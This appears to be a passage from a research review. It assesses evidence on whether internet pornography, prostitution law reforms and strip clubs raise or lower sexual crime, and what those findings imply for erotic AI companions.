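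The matching channel is the internet's effect on who meets whom. Dating sites and chat rooms can bring offenders into contact with victims they would never have met, which would raise crime. The internet also keeps people at home, which would lower crime, as violent films lowered it in Dahl and DellaVigna's study of American cinemas. This channel could therefore raise or lower crime overall.

The direct channel is a change in a person's own propensity to offend. The study concludes that this propensity rises by a "non-negligible" amount and suggests pornography as a possible reason, but it measured internet adoption rather than what people watched. The early abstract described pornography as "plausibly" responsible, which the published version changed to "possibly".

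### Germany: less child sexual abuse, no clear effect on rape

Nolte's study of Germany uses a chance difference in which villages could get broadband. In the 1960s, West Germany built a telephone network that connected each home by copper wire to a local hub called a main distribution frame. The length of the wire did not affect phone calls, but DSL, the early broadband technology, did not work over more than about 4,200 metres of copper. Forty years later, some villages could get broadband, while others were too far from their hub.

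Nolte compared small municipalities that shared a frame but lay at different distances from it. Within the distance limit, about 86 percent of households could get DSL, and the share fell steeply beyond it. Nolte measured the change in recorded crime from 1996–1999, before DSL, to 2005–2008.

For each percentage-point rise in DSL availability, recorded child sexual abuse fell by a statistically significant 0.59 per 100,000 people. The estimate for rape was close to zero, and the estimate for murder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sexual offences as a whole fell slightly, but not significantly.

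The estimate for child sexual abuse is too large to take literally. Before broadband, the recorded rate was about 10 per 100,000 people. By 2005–2008, 84 percent of households could get DSL, so the estimate implies that broadband prevented about 50 cases per 100,000, and that without it the rate would have risen sixfold in less than a decade. Chance error is one reason for caution, because a 95 percent confidence interval based on Nolte's standard error runs from about −1.2 to almost zero, so a much smaller benefit would also fit the data.

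The result also depends heavily on the method. Nolte found no link to child sexual abuse when comparing changes in crime with changes in DSL availability without the distance rule. With the rule, other reasonable choices gave estimates from −0.23 to −1.04. The effect was weak and not significant in 2005–2006 but stronger in 2007–2008. Nolte left out 151 municipalities that were far from a frame but had good DSL coverage, perhaps because of special investment. Including them made the estimates somewhat smaller.

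Nolte also tested whether the near and far municipalities were already on different paths between 1996 and 1999. The difference was not significant, but the test could easily have missed one as large as the whole effect found in the main analysis. That analysis estimated that the far municipalities had about 2.8 more cases per 100,000 than they would have had with better coverage. In the earlier period, their rate grew by 1.4 per 100,000 more than that of the near municipalities, with a margin of error of nearly 6.

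Nolte examined the same three channels as the Norwegian study. Lower Saxony had introduced online crime reporting by 2007, so Nolte removed the state from the data. The estimated fall in child sexual abuse became larger, which suggests that easier reporting had, if anything, hidden part of the fall. Nolte also looked at matching, meaning how often potential offenders and victims met. Broadband had no detectable effect on total other crime, which should have fallen if potential offenders were staying at home. Another German study that Nolte cites found that people with home internet saw friends and went to bars and cinemas as often as before. But Nolte could not test whether offenders used the internet to search for victims.

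That left the direct channel, for which Nolte had some unusual evidence. In 2007–2008, recorded offences involving illegal pornography rose where DSL became more available, and in Lower Saxony more than 90 percent of such cases involved material about children. Places with a larger increase in these offences also tended to have a larger fall in child sexual abuse. Nolte infers that some potential offenders used the material instead of abusing a child. Police activity could also explain the pattern, since these offences come to light mainly when somebody looks for them. Even if Nolte is right, local abuse figures leave out the children whom others abused to make the material. Nolte calls the growth of such material an adverse effect in itself.

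Nolte later published the journal version, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (2019), under the name Diegmann. Its abstract reports substitution for sex crime in general, attributes it to neither reporting nor matching, and again gives "extreme media" an important role.

### The United States: less reported rape

Kendall (2007), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, compared American states between 1998 and 2003, when the share of households with internet rose from 29 to 60 percent. The increase varied widely by state, from 24 to 64 percent in North Dakota but only from 28 to 47 percent in New Mexico.

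In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, Kendall split the states into quick and slow adopters of the internet. Between 1995 and 2003, reported rape fell by 4.7 per 100,000 people in the quick group and by 2.5 in the slow group, a difference of 2.2. Kendall then controlled for many other factors, including the age of the population, policing, imprisonment, income and alcohol consumption. In that analysis, a 10-percentage-point rise in home internet access went with a 7.3 percent fall in reported rape.

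Earlier American studies had found more reported rape in states where pornographic magazines sold well. Kendall objects that these studies compared states at one point in time and did not fully control for age. Young men buy more pornography and commit more rapes, so a state with many young men will have more of both.

Kendall's results fit substitution. Home internet had no significant link with murder, robbery, theft or most other offences Kendall tested, but arrests for prostitution fell. When Kendall divided rape arrests by age, the fall was significant only among men aged 15 to 19. If privacy matters, the effect should be largest in this group, because most teenagers lived with their parents and had few ways to obtain or hide a magazine. Dating sites seem a less likely explanation, since about half of the users in one large survey were over 25, and rape arrests did not fall significantly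 among older men.

Kendall's headline figure is less secure. *According to new study, access to a computer at home appears to CAUSE rape*, a deliberately absurdly titled blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, focuses on one of Kendall's control variables, home computer ownership. In the same analysis, a 10-point rise in computer ownership went with about 6.4 percent more rape. Almost everyone who got home internet at that time also had a computer. If both rise by 10 points, the two effects nearly cancel and reported rape falls by less than 1 percent.

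Kendall controlled for computer ownership to separate the effect of the internet from that of technology in general, which might, for example, help the police. This aim is reasonable, but the effects are hard to separate because computers and internet access nearly always arrive together. Kendall also ran 8,192 versions of the analysis, one for every possible combination of 13 control variables. Half leave out computer ownership, which partly addresses this problem. Every version linked the internet to less rape, but only 31 percent of the results were statistically significant, and the average effect was a fall of 3.1 percent rather than 7.3 percent.

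Kendall had no usable instrumental variable for internet access. Two of the candidates, sales taxes and magazine subscriptions, predicted access too weakly. The state comparisons are therefore more vulnerable to bias from unmeasured differences between states than the Norwegian and German studies are, though they are still better evidence than a single country's trend.

### Why the results differ

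Part of the disagreement disappears when we put the three estimates for rape in the same units. In the table, the German interval comes from Nolte's standard error, and the American rate comes from the 93,433 rapes reported in 2003.

| Study | Measure of exposure | Change in reported rape per 100,000 people, for each 1-point rise | As a share of the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Broadband Internet*, early version | Internet use | +0.14 | about +0.9% |
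| Nolte | Households that could get DSL | +0.07 (−0.8 to +0.9) | about +1% (−12% to +14%) |
| Kendall | Households with home internet | about −0.23 | about −0.7% |

Nolte detected no effect on rape in Germany, but this doesn't contradict the Norwegian result. Rape figures were available for only 505 small municipalities, and the confidence interval includes both Kendall's estimate and effects several times the size of the Norwegian one, so the study could not have detected an effect of the size found in either of the other countries.

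The estimates for Norway and the United States conflict, as they are almost equal in size but opposite in direction. The estimates for child sexual abuse in Norway and Germany also differ in direction, although the Norwegian one is imprecise and the German one is implausibly large.

Some of the remaining difference could arise because the studies cover different populations. An instrumental variable estimate applies only to places whose internet access changed because of the instrument. In Germany, these were villages far from a telephone hub. In Norway, the mix of municipalities became more rural as the roll-out continued. Kendall's figures cover whole states, including their cities.

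The studies also measure effects over different lengths of time. The Norwegian study follows changes from year to year, while the German one compares periods nine years apart. Kendall looked for effects within the same year and warns that slow, cumulative effects would not show up. If early benefits gave way to later harm, a short study would show a more favorable result than a long one. The results don't fit that pattern neatly, since the German study has the longest gap and found a benefit.

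Internet pornography also replaced different things in different countries. Nolte suggests that Germans may already have had plenty of legal pornography on video, so broadband changed where they watched it more than how much they watched. The internet might then have had little effect on rape in Germany even if pornography does increase it. Testing this would require measuring how much pornography people watched before and after they went online, which none of the three studies did.

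The main difficulty is that the internet brought much more than pornography, and people in different countries may have used it differently. A Norwegian who met someone through a chat room and an American teenager who stayed home to look at pornographic pictures would both count as internet users. Studies could therefore find opposite effects of internet access and both be correct, without isolating the effect of pornography.

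### What carries over to a chatbot

A chatbot shares only some of the internet's possible effects. It doesn't introduce its user to new people, so if the Norwegian increase came partly from offenders meeting victims online, that part wouldn't apply. The effect of time spent at home still applies, as does any direct effect on the user's propensity to offend. But these studies measured the direct effect least well. The Norwegian and German researchers inferred it largely by testing other explanations, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether it increases or reduces offending.

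In 1969 or 2000, many men went from having little pornography to a great deal. Someone who starts using an erotic companion in 2026 can usually watch unlimited free pornography already, so the additional effect could also be much smaller. It could differ in kind as well, because a companion answers its user and adapts to what the user wants. National crime rates contain no information about such a difference, and Kendall could not even separate violent from non-violent pornography.

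If 3 percent of adults took up erotic companions, and this affected rape as much as an equal rise in internet use did, reported rape would rise by about 3 percent under the Norwegian estimate and fall by about 2 percent under Kendall's. Either change would be hard to notice in national figures.

On this evidence, giving adults more sexual material is unlikely by itself to cause a large national increase in rape. But the evidence does not justify a company's promise that its product will reduce sexual crime. The American study, which has the most encouraging results on rape, found a significant effect only among men aged 15 to 19, and a service with effective age checks would exclude those under 18.

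## Prostitution laws, strip clubs and reported rape

If sexual outlets replace sexual violence, reported rape should fall when paid sex becomes easier to buy and rise when a government bans it. Five studies often cited for substitution report this pattern. A journal has since retracted one, and critics have found serious problems with the data in two others. The remaining two, from Rhode Island and the Netherlands, are reasonable evidence that recorded sexual offences fell. They don't show that men bought sex instead of committing rape, because safer conditions for sex workers could also explain the fall.

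### Rhode Island's court ruling

In *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, Cunningham and Shah (2018) studied a legal change in Rhode Island that few people expected. In 1980 the state legislature amended its prostitution law so that courts could deal more quickly with people who sold sex on the street. The amendment also removed the words that made prostitution itself a crime, which left no law against selling sex indoors. Police kept arresting massage parlour workers until 2003, when a judge ruled in favour of a group of them. Indoor prostitution was then legal in practice until the legislature banned it in 2009.

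The ruling changed the market quickly. In an earlier working paper, Cunningham and Shah report that massage parlour advertisements in a Providence weekly rose from about 6 to 12.5 an issue, while restaurant advertisements barely changed. Prostitution arrests fell from 381 a year to 275, and the price of indoor sex fell by about 15 percent.

They first used difference-in-differences and found that reported rape in Rhode Island fell by about 39 percent relative to other states. But Rhode Island's rape rate had been rising before the ruling while the national rate had not, so they also built a synthetic control, the weighted average of other states that best matched Rhode Island's earlier history. It was 60 percent South Dakota, with Idaho and Iowa making up the rest. Compared with this average, Rhode Island had 824 fewer reported rapes from 2004 to 2009, a fall of 31 percent, and 1,035 fewer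 cases of gonorrhoea among women, a fall of 39 percent. The published version gives 30 percent for rape and more than 40 percent for gonorrhoea.

Only one state changed its law, so the result could be chance. When Cunningham and Shah repeated the rape analysis as if each of the other states had made the change, only Arkansas departed more sharply from its synthetic control. Rhode Island ranked second of 42, and the probability of ranking that high by chance is about 5 percent. Rhode Island also matched its synthetic control fairly loosely before 2003, partly because reported rape spiked in South Dakota in the early 1990s. A comparison of Providence with other north-eastern cities showed a similar fall of 33 percent, but 14 cities are too few for this kind of test to rule out chance.

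Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, object that Rhode Island decriminalised indoor prostitution in 1980, so a study that dates the change to 2003 ignores 23 years of data. This objection is weak because Cunningham and Shah describe the 1980 amendment themselves, and their method depends on when police and sellers changed their behaviour. The arrests and advertisements suggest that this happened in 2003.

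Lachapelle and colleagues have a better point about the rape figures. The reported rate per 100,000 people was 39.3 in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate was 40 percent below the 2003 rate, but only 22 percent below the average for 2001 and 2002. An unusually bad year is normally followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the law. The spike could exaggerate the difference-in-differences estimate, which allows each state its own trend, because one high year just before the reform tilts that trend upwards. The synthetic control estimate is less vulnerable because it uses data back to 1960 and averages each year with the one before, and it is smaller.

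The study has critics on both sides of the debate about legalisation. Hughes, one of Lachapelle's co-authors, sits on the board of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against prostitution. But Maggie McNeill, who supports decriminalisation, also called the study "deeply flawed" in Reason's *No, Rhode Island Didn't 'Accidentally' Decriminalize Prostitution*. McNeill disputes that the 1980 change was an accident, citing a lawsuit that a sex workers' organisation had filed against the state. Whether it was an accident matters little for the estimates, which only require that the timing of the 2003 ruling was unrelated to trends in rape.

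### Street zones in Dutch cities

The Dutch evidence comes from several cities that acted in different years, so a single unusual year affects the results less. Between 1983 and 2004, nine cities opened a *tippelzone*, an area where people could legally buy and sell sex on the street during fixed hours at night. The zones had washing facilities, clean needles, medical help and a supervised place for workers to take their clients. *Street Prostitution Zones and Crime* (Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw, 2017) used difference-in-differences to compare registered crime in the 25 largest Dutch cities from 1994 to 2011.

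In the first two years after a zone opened, registered sexual abuse and rape fell by 32 percent in cities that let anyone work there and by 40 percent in cities that required a licence. From the third year on, the combined rate did not differ significantly from its level before the opening. Over the whole period the average fall was 16 percent, and it came almost entirely from sexual abuse, which fell by 32 percent. Rape fell by about 3 percent overall, which was not statistically significant, although it fell more in the first two years.

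The main estimates leave out Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, which have little or no data from before their zones opened. Utrecht's zone also opened before the data begin. This leaves five medium-sized cities where Bisschop and colleagues could observe crime before and after a zone opened. Only two of these cities required licences from the start.

The numbers of offences were also small. The average rates imply that a medium-sized city with a zone had about 26 registered cases of sexual abuse and rape a year, about 10 of them sexual abuse. A fall of a third is about nine cases, and the statistics office rounded every count to the nearest five.

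Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. All five cities had a sharp drop immediately after their zones opened, and their rates had not been falling relative to other cities beforehand. Bisschop and colleagues also repeated the analysis 999 times using made-up opening dates for cities that never had a zone. About 9 percent of these trials produced a fall as large as the real 16 percent, but fewer than 1 percent produced a fall in sexual abuse as large as the real one. The researchers found no sign that offences had moved to cities within 50 kilometres.

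### Sweden and the rest of Europe

Two studies of national laws report larger effects, but Swedish crime complicates the findings of both. According to Gao and Petrova's summary, *Do Prostitution Laws Affect Rape Rates?* (2022) compared 31 European countries from 1990 to 2017, when eight liberalised prostitution and six prohibited it. Liberalisation was associated with about 3 fewer reported rapes per 100,000 people, and prohibition with about 11 more. The study found no effect on homicide, burglary or robbery. The effect on rape was larger where men had more difficulty finding a partner, as expected if substitution occurs.

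The estimate for prohibition is surprisingly large. An increase of 11 per 100,000 would more than double the sample's average rate of 9. The strongest effect came from the Nordic model, which punishes clients but not sex workers. Sweden introduced the first such law in 1999.

An anonymous data scientist compared some of the study's data with official sources and found the largest discrepancies in the years around major changes to the law in Sweden and Spain. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows corrections in science, published the full critique.

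| Country and year | Reported rapes per 100,000 in Gao and Petrova's data | Figure in official sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1998 | 14 | 22 |
| Sweden, 1999 | 14 | 24 |
| Sweden, 2000 | 25 | 23 |
| Spain, 1999 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| Spain, 2000 | 4.3 | 14.0 |

In the study's data, rape in Sweden rises by 79 percent just after the ban, but in the official figures it hardly changes. Spain liberalised prostitution in 1995, and the study's figures for Spain are far below the official ones, which makes liberalisation look better. The official Spanish rate jumps from about 3 in 1994 to 15 in 1998, probably because the authorities began to count more offences as rape. Adjusting for that would be reasonable and might explain the study's lower figures, but according to the data scientist, the article mentions no adjustment.

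The data also lack British figures from 2009 onwards. Britain was a comparison country, and its rate of reported rape rose from 27 to 92 per 100,000 between 2009 and 2017. Leaving out that rise makes any rise in countries with a ban look more unusual than it was.

Sweden has widened its definition of rape several times, which casts doubt on Gao and Petrova's claim that European definitions are "well-harmonized", one of their justifications for comparing countries. After a 2018 reform defined rape as sex without consent, recorded rapes rose by 75 percent, and Sweden's crime prevention council attributed the increase to the new law. That reform came after the study period, but Sweden had also widened the definition in 1992–1993 and 2005, and other countries changed theirs within a few years of changing their prostitution laws.

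The data scientist also objects that Gao and Petrova made a coding mistake by using a single indicator for the second year after a reform and every later year. This objection is less convincing, because economists often group later years this way and the label "Year 2+" suggests the grouping was deliberate.

An editor of the *Journal of Law and Economics* would not investigate, according to Retraction Watch's *Editor won't investigate data concerns*. The data scientist's emails do not include a rerun of the main analysis with official figures, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain. Because the errors around the Swedish ban are so large, the estimate for the Nordic model deserves very little weight.

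In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Population Economics*, Riccardo Ciacci, an economist at the Universidad Pontificia Comillas in Spain, studied the Swedish ban on its own and estimated that it had increased reported rape by 44 to 62 percent. That increase would have taken the official Swedish rate from 22 per 100,000 in 1998 to between 32 and 36, but the rate was 24 in 1999 and 23 in 2000. The estimate could be correct only if reported rape would have fallen steeply without the ban.

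The economists Joop Adema, Olle Folke and Johanna Rickne noticed the same mismatch within days and challenged the paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction*, the journal appointed a committee, which found no misconduct but found a "fundamental error" involving multicollinearity. This occurs when two or more variables move so closely together that the software can't separate their effects. For example, an analysis might include one indicator for the period after a ban and another for each year. The yearly indicators already contain the information in the first one, so the software has to drop one of the indicators, and the number it then reports for the ban may no longer measure the ban's effect.

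The journal asked Ciacci for a correction, rejected several drafts, and in March 2025 published the new analysis as a separate paper. In June 2025 it retracted the original, calling the results and conclusions incorrect and unsupported by the data. Ciacci's university found no misconduct but criticised the study's methods.

Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026), in *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, re-analysed both of Ciacci's papers. They found that several analyses used different variables or methods from those described in the text, or estimated a different relationship. These discrepancies affected five estimation strategies in the 2024 paper and every result in the 2025 paper that indicated a large effect. When they ran the analyses as described, they found no evidence that the ban had increased rape.

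Ciacci disputes the retraction on several grounds, which Retraction Watch reports along with Ciacci's own comments:

- A result that fails some robustness checks is not necessarily incorrect.
- The 2025 paper estimated a different quantity, weighted by population, so it can't refute the 2024 one.
- The journal's committee examined the work for nearly a year without recommending retraction.
- A separate replication paper by Ciacci found that the original coding error did not drive the results.
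- The supposed coding error in the 2025 paper was only a typing mistake in the description of how the analysis handled seasons.
- Adema and colleagues concede in their appendix that a correct analysis can still produce large and significant estimates.

Ciacci also attributes the retraction to a harassment campaign on social media. The critics deny harassing anyone, and the publisher denies that social media influenced its decision. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an industry body, concluded that the journal had followed due process.

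Ciacci is right that a fragile result has not necessarily been disproved. The Swedish ban may have had some effect that researchers can't detect in national figures, because it covered the whole country and left no region for comparison. But that possibility doesn't support the claim of a 44 to 62 percent increase. Researchers can analyse a series of crime figures in many defensible ways, and a few of those will usually produce a large effect by chance. The concession in the appendix is therefore weak evidence unless there was a reason to prefer those versions before seeing the results.

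### Strip clubs in New York

Before the Swedish study, Ciacci co-wrote *The Effect of Adult Entertainment Establishments on Sex Crime* (Ciacci and Sviatschi, 2021), on venues that sell sexual entertainment and, in some cases, illegal sex. Ciacci and Sviatschi matched the opening dates of New York strip clubs, gentlemen's clubs and escort services with police data from 2004 to mid-2012. They report that sex crime in a police precinct fell by 13 percent one week after a venue opened. The fall was larger at night, when most venues are open. They found no change in other crimes, in sex crime in neighbouring precincts or in the number of street sex workers. They concluded that potential offenders had gone to the venues instead of committing sex crimes.

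In absolute terms, the effect is very small. The average precinct recorded one sex crime about every 32 days, so a 13 percent fall means one fewer every 35 weeks. Researchers could detect such a change only by pooling accurate dates and counts from many precincts and openings.

del Pozo, Moskos and colleagues (2023), in *Registering a proposed business reduces police stops of innocent people?*, argue that the study had neither. All four are current or former police officers, and three of them worked with these data in New York. Their first complaint concerns the opening dates, which Ciacci and Sviatschi took mainly from the day a business registered with the state. An owner registers early, before finding premises, passing inspections and hiring staff. A club that wants to sell alcohol must also register before applying for a liquor licence, which took about six months. In the week after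 registration, then, most new clubs had no customers. Escort services raise a different problem, because they send workers all over the city, so an office address tells us little about where clients are.

The crime data came from "stop and frisk" reports, which officers fill in when they stop someone on suspicion. About 94 percent of the stops that del Pozo and colleagues examined ended without an arrest. After a single rape, officers might stop a dozen men who fit a description, and the study would count a dozen sex crimes. In *No, this paper on strip clubs and sex crimes was never gonna get retracted*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) points to one week with nearly 200 such stops, compared with about 20 in a typical week. Del Pozo suspects that police were searching for one serial offender.

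Ciacci and Sviatschi (2022) defend both measures in a comment on an earlier version of this critique. They had also used business directories for the dates, and they note that many venues, including escort services, don't sell alcohol. The estimate stayed the same when they added the number of liquor licences in each precinct to the analysis. They object that the 94 percent figure covers stops for all crimes, and that a sex crime may not lead to an arrest because victims are often afraid to cooperate. When they counted only stops that ended in an arrest for a sex crime, the estimated fall was smaller but not clearly different from the original. They had also found a fall in complaints to the police.

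The reply deals better with the objection about crimes than with the one about dates. Complaints are a reasonable measure of reported crime, and del Pozo and colleagues accept that these also fell, though more slowly and by less. But controlling for liquor licences doesn't answer the objection about dates, because the critics were saying that a club can't attract potential offenders before it opens, not that licences reduce crime. Changing the measure of crime can't fix that problem either.

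Ciacci and Sviatschi also argue that random errors in the data would make the effect look smaller than it is, so the real fall may be larger than 13 percent. Random errors sometimes do this, but Gelman warns that researchers rely on this argument too readily. The argument doesn't apply when a variable measures the wrong event.

A commenter on Gelman's post offers the best defence of the study by asking why stops fall so sharply just after the registration dates if those dates are meaningless. Another suggests that the researchers tried enough versions of the analysis for a pattern to appear by chance. Neither explanation has been proven, but an effect within a week of registration is hard to explain by substitution if the club opens months later. Gelman saw no good evidence for the study's claim, but did not expect the journal to retract the paper, because journals mostly reserve retraction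 for misconduct.

### Whether clients were substituting

That leaves Rhode Island and the Netherlands. Cunningham and Shah looked for signs of substitution in a 1992 American survey. Men who admitted forcing a woman to have sex were 18 percentage points more likely than other men to have paid for sex. This overlap is necessary for substitution, because a cheaper market can't divert offenders who would never use it. But we would also see it if hostile men were more likely to do both, or if paying for sex made men more coercive. Cunningham and Shah call their discussion of mechanisms "merely suggestive", though they think substitution probably explains part of the fall in reported rape.

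The main rival explanation is that sex workers became safer. Legal indoor businesses can install locks and cameras and hire guards, and their workers can call the police without fear of arrest. The fall in gonorrhoea suggests that conditions in Rhode Island changed. Cunningham and Shah attribute it to new workers with a lower risk of infection and to safer sexual practices, neither of which involves men giving up rape.

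In the Netherlands, improved safety for street workers could account for much of the fall in registered offences. In a survey of street workers in Nijmegen's zone, 27 percent had suffered abuse in the previous year and 16 percent had been raped, yet 95 percent felt safer inside the zone than elsewhere. More than 80 different women worked there each month before the city introduced licences in 2007. At those rates, about 22 of 80 women would have suffered abuse in a year and 13 would have been raped. The average city recorded only about nine fewer offences, so a modest improvement in these women's safety could explain much of the fall. The main objection is that street workers rarely report violence, so most of these crimes would never have appeared in the police figures.

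Cunningham and Shah make a similar objection for Rhode Island. They argue that sex workers were probably the victims in few of the rapes police recorded before the ruling, so protecting them could not have reduced the total by 30 percent. This is a fair argument, but they had no data on the victims. Neither did Bisschop and colleagues, who say they can't separate protection for sex workers from a fall in violence against women in general. Ciacci and Sviatschi nevertheless say both studies found fewer sex crimes against sex workers.

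Changes in policing might also explain the drop in reported rape, since officers who stop raiding massage parlours have more time for other crimes. Cunningham and Shah consider this unlikely because the office that raided the parlours did not investigate rape. Total police employment also didn't change noticeably, although their data on it end in 2005. The Dutch zones brought extra supervision, including 11 additional officers in Amsterdam, which could have deterred violence nearby. A general increase in policing is unlikely, because theft and public disorder did not fall across the cities.

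Changes in reporting could bias the figures in either direction. Sex workers who trust the police more should report more rapes, which would hide part of a real fall. But if offenders moved to victims who are less likely to report, recorded rapes would fall without any change in violence. Bisschop and colleagues couldn't test this, but they see no clear reason to expect it, since street workers already report so little. Cunningham and Shah checked with the police and the FBI that Rhode Island had not changed its definition of rape. Several of the state's police forces adopted a new recording system from 2004, but Providence, which had the largest fall that year, did not adopt it until 2007.

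The timing of the Dutch results doesn't fit lasting substitution very well, because most of the fall had disappeared by the third year, when the zones were still open. Bisschop and colleagues suggest that the zones may have thrilled potential offenders only briefly. Alternatively, competition or limits on numbers may have pushed some workers back to more dangerous places. The second explanation also fits what happened when cities introduced licences in zones that had been open to all. Many workers had to leave, and registered sexual abuse rose by about 50 percent. But substitution could also explain this rise, because the number of clients in Nijmegen's zone fell by about a third at the same time.

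If outlets prevent rape, closing them should increase it. The closures in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague had no statistically significant effect on rape, but the estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than half. Rhode Island's 2009 ban could have provided a similar test, but Cunningham and Shah's main estimates end that year.

Some critics reject the premise altogether. In Esther (2023), *Do prostitution laws in Europe affect the incidence of rape?*, a survivor of prostitution objects to treating paid sex as "substitute rape". The committee at Ciacci's university called the Swedish study's framing "reductionist and dehumanizing" because it treated men as consumers who choose among a partner, a prostitute and rape. That description is plainly wrong for most men, but substitution only requires it to be true of some offenders.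 The more relevant problem is that buying sex may not divert offenders who act mainly out of hostility or a wish for control.

In the Netherlands, safer working conditions are at least as plausible an explanation for the fall in reported rape as substitution. Substitution is harder to dismiss in Rhode Island, where the fall lasted longer and sex workers were probably a small share of recorded victims. But Rhode Island is one small state, and its data show a strange spike in the year of the reform.

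### Why paid sex is a weak model for a chatbot

If these reforms reduced sexual offences by protecting sex workers, the benefit does not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot has no worker to protect. It could reduce violence against sex workers only by drawing clients away from them, which would also cost the workers income. None of the five studies measured anything like this.

If the reforms reduced rape by giving men a substitute, erotic chatbots might have some of the same effect, but they can provide only attention, conversation and fantasy, not physical contact or another person's company. Men in Rhode Island could already find pornography online in 2003, so if legal massage parlours stopped some of them from committing rape, the parlours must have offered something that pornography didn't. An erotic companion is interactive, so it may be a closer substitute than a video, but it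 may still lack whatever the parlours provided.

Strip clubs are a better comparison in this respect because they mainly sell arousal and attention rather than sex. However, the only study of them covered here has the least reliable measure of when the outlet became available.

A sex worker can refuse a request, end a meeting or call for help, and the client pays for each visit. An AI companion may cost a flat monthly fee and be available all night. This could make it better at keeping a man at home, as violent films did, but it also means there is no other person who can say no. Studies of prostitution can't show the net effect of these two differences.

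Companion users may also differ from men who buy sex. Bisschop and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of men who bought sex said they would rape a woman if they could get away with it, compared with 2 percent of other men. Such answers are a crude measure of risk, but they suggest that prostitution laws affect a group with an unusually high share of potential offenders. If fewer companion users are dangerous, companions have less violence to prevent, and the effect of prostitution laws on clients, even if real, would greatly overstate the benefit per companion user.

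In UCLA's *Decriminalizing prostitution linked to fewer STDs and rapes*, Shah said the study supported conclusions about Rhode Island but not about "some other policy environment". Applying the result to erotic chatbots is a much bigger step than applying it to another state's prostitution laws.

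## Pornography use and sexual aggression in individual men

National crime figures do not separate men whom pornography might make less dangerous from men whom it might make more dangerous, so researchers have to ask individual men what they watch and whether they have been sexually aggressive. In such surveys, men who often watch violent pornography report somewhat more sexual aggression than other men. Nobody has yet shown how much of this difference is due to the material rather than to the kind of man who chooses it. The evidence on pornography in general is mixed.

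### Why two meta-analyses disagree

*A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries, all measuring aggressive acts rather than attitudes. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. This held for men and women, in the United States and elsewhere, and in both one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. The link was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone into sex, than for physical aggression.

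Krahé and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so pornography use would account for about 8 percent of the variation in aggression between people. If pornography use and aggression both followed a bell curve, 59 percent of people who used more pornography than the median would also be more aggressive than the median, compared with 41 percent of those who used less. Aggression doesn't follow a bell curve, because most people report none, so these percentages are only a rough guide. A link of this size could matter across a population, but it is a poor predictor of any one man's behavior.

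Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, were more sceptical. Using experiments, surveys and crime statistics going back to the 1970s, they found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. Dowling and Doherty (2025), of the Australian Institute of Criminology, give the most detailed account of both meta-analyses in *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*. They report that after a correction for unpublished studies, the correlation for violent pornography fell just below the minimum that Ferguson and Hartley had set for practical importance. Ferguson and Hartley also found less sexual aggression where pornography was more available, but that finding depends on national crime trends, which many other changes affect.

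Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured pornography use, because people who watch violent pornography usually watch a lot of other pornography too. Estévez-García, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*, surveyed 2,181 young Spanish adults who watched pornography, half of them women. Viewing of non-violent content correlated at 0.75 with viewing of coercive content and at 0.77 with viewing of physical aggression. A survey that asks only how often someone watches pornography will therefore pick up part of any link between violent content and sexual aggression. Wright and colleagues could be right that pornography use predicts aggression even if Ferguson and Hartley are also right that the non-violent part adds nothing.

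Results also depend on whether researchers use a raw correlation or adjust for other differences between people, such as self-control. The adjusted figure is usually smaller, but not always more accurate. The raw correlation exaggerates pornography's effect if hostile men seek it out, but adjusting for hostility hides some of the harm if pornography makes men hostile.

The two teams also seem to contradict each other about longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Wright and colleagues found the link in these studies, while Ferguson and Hartley considered this evidence particularly weak and saw no sign of long-term effects. But according to Dowling and Doherty, Ferguson and Hartley couldn't combine the longitudinal studies of violent pornography, so their conclusion covers only non-violent pornography. Several individual studies, including one of college men in Brazil, have found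 that violent pornography use predicts slightly more sexual aggression later.

Ferguson and Hartley's most serious criticism is of the studies' quality. Studies that followed more of the best research practices tended to find smaller links between pornography use and sexual aggression, while those with citation bias, a sign that the researchers expected a particular result, found larger ones. This suggests that weak methods and researchers' expectations have inflated the average link. Careful studies may also find smaller links because they control for more variables, which brings back the question of which variables researchers should control for.

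According to a university account of the work (UTSA, 2020), the two researchers think hostility, callousness and delinquency have much stronger effects than pornography. Whether they are right depends on which estimate for pornography we accept. Herzberg, Brunner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 300 men for *The Critical Role of Empathy Over Dominance/Nurturance in Predicting Sexual Aggression* and found a correlation of 0.29 between hostile sexism and sexual aggression. That is almost the same as Wright and colleagues' average for pornography, but far above the weak link that Ferguson and Hartley found.

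The figure of 0.28 is probably too high an estimate of pornography's own effect, because it includes any existing differences between heavy and light users. Ferguson and Hartley's separation of violent from non-violent material is more useful, but it depends on researchers being able to tell the two apart.

### What counts as violent pornography

Definitions of violent pornography vary widely. Dowling and Doherty counted 11 kinds of behaviour, from hair-pulling and insults to apparent attempts to escape. Estévez-García and colleagues counted any scene that shows physical aggression, pain or a lack of consent, even if the performers present it as a consensual game. Both definitions therefore put recordings of real assaults in the same category as consensual bondage. Dowling and Doherty note that nobody knows whether these kinds of material differ in their links with sexual violence.

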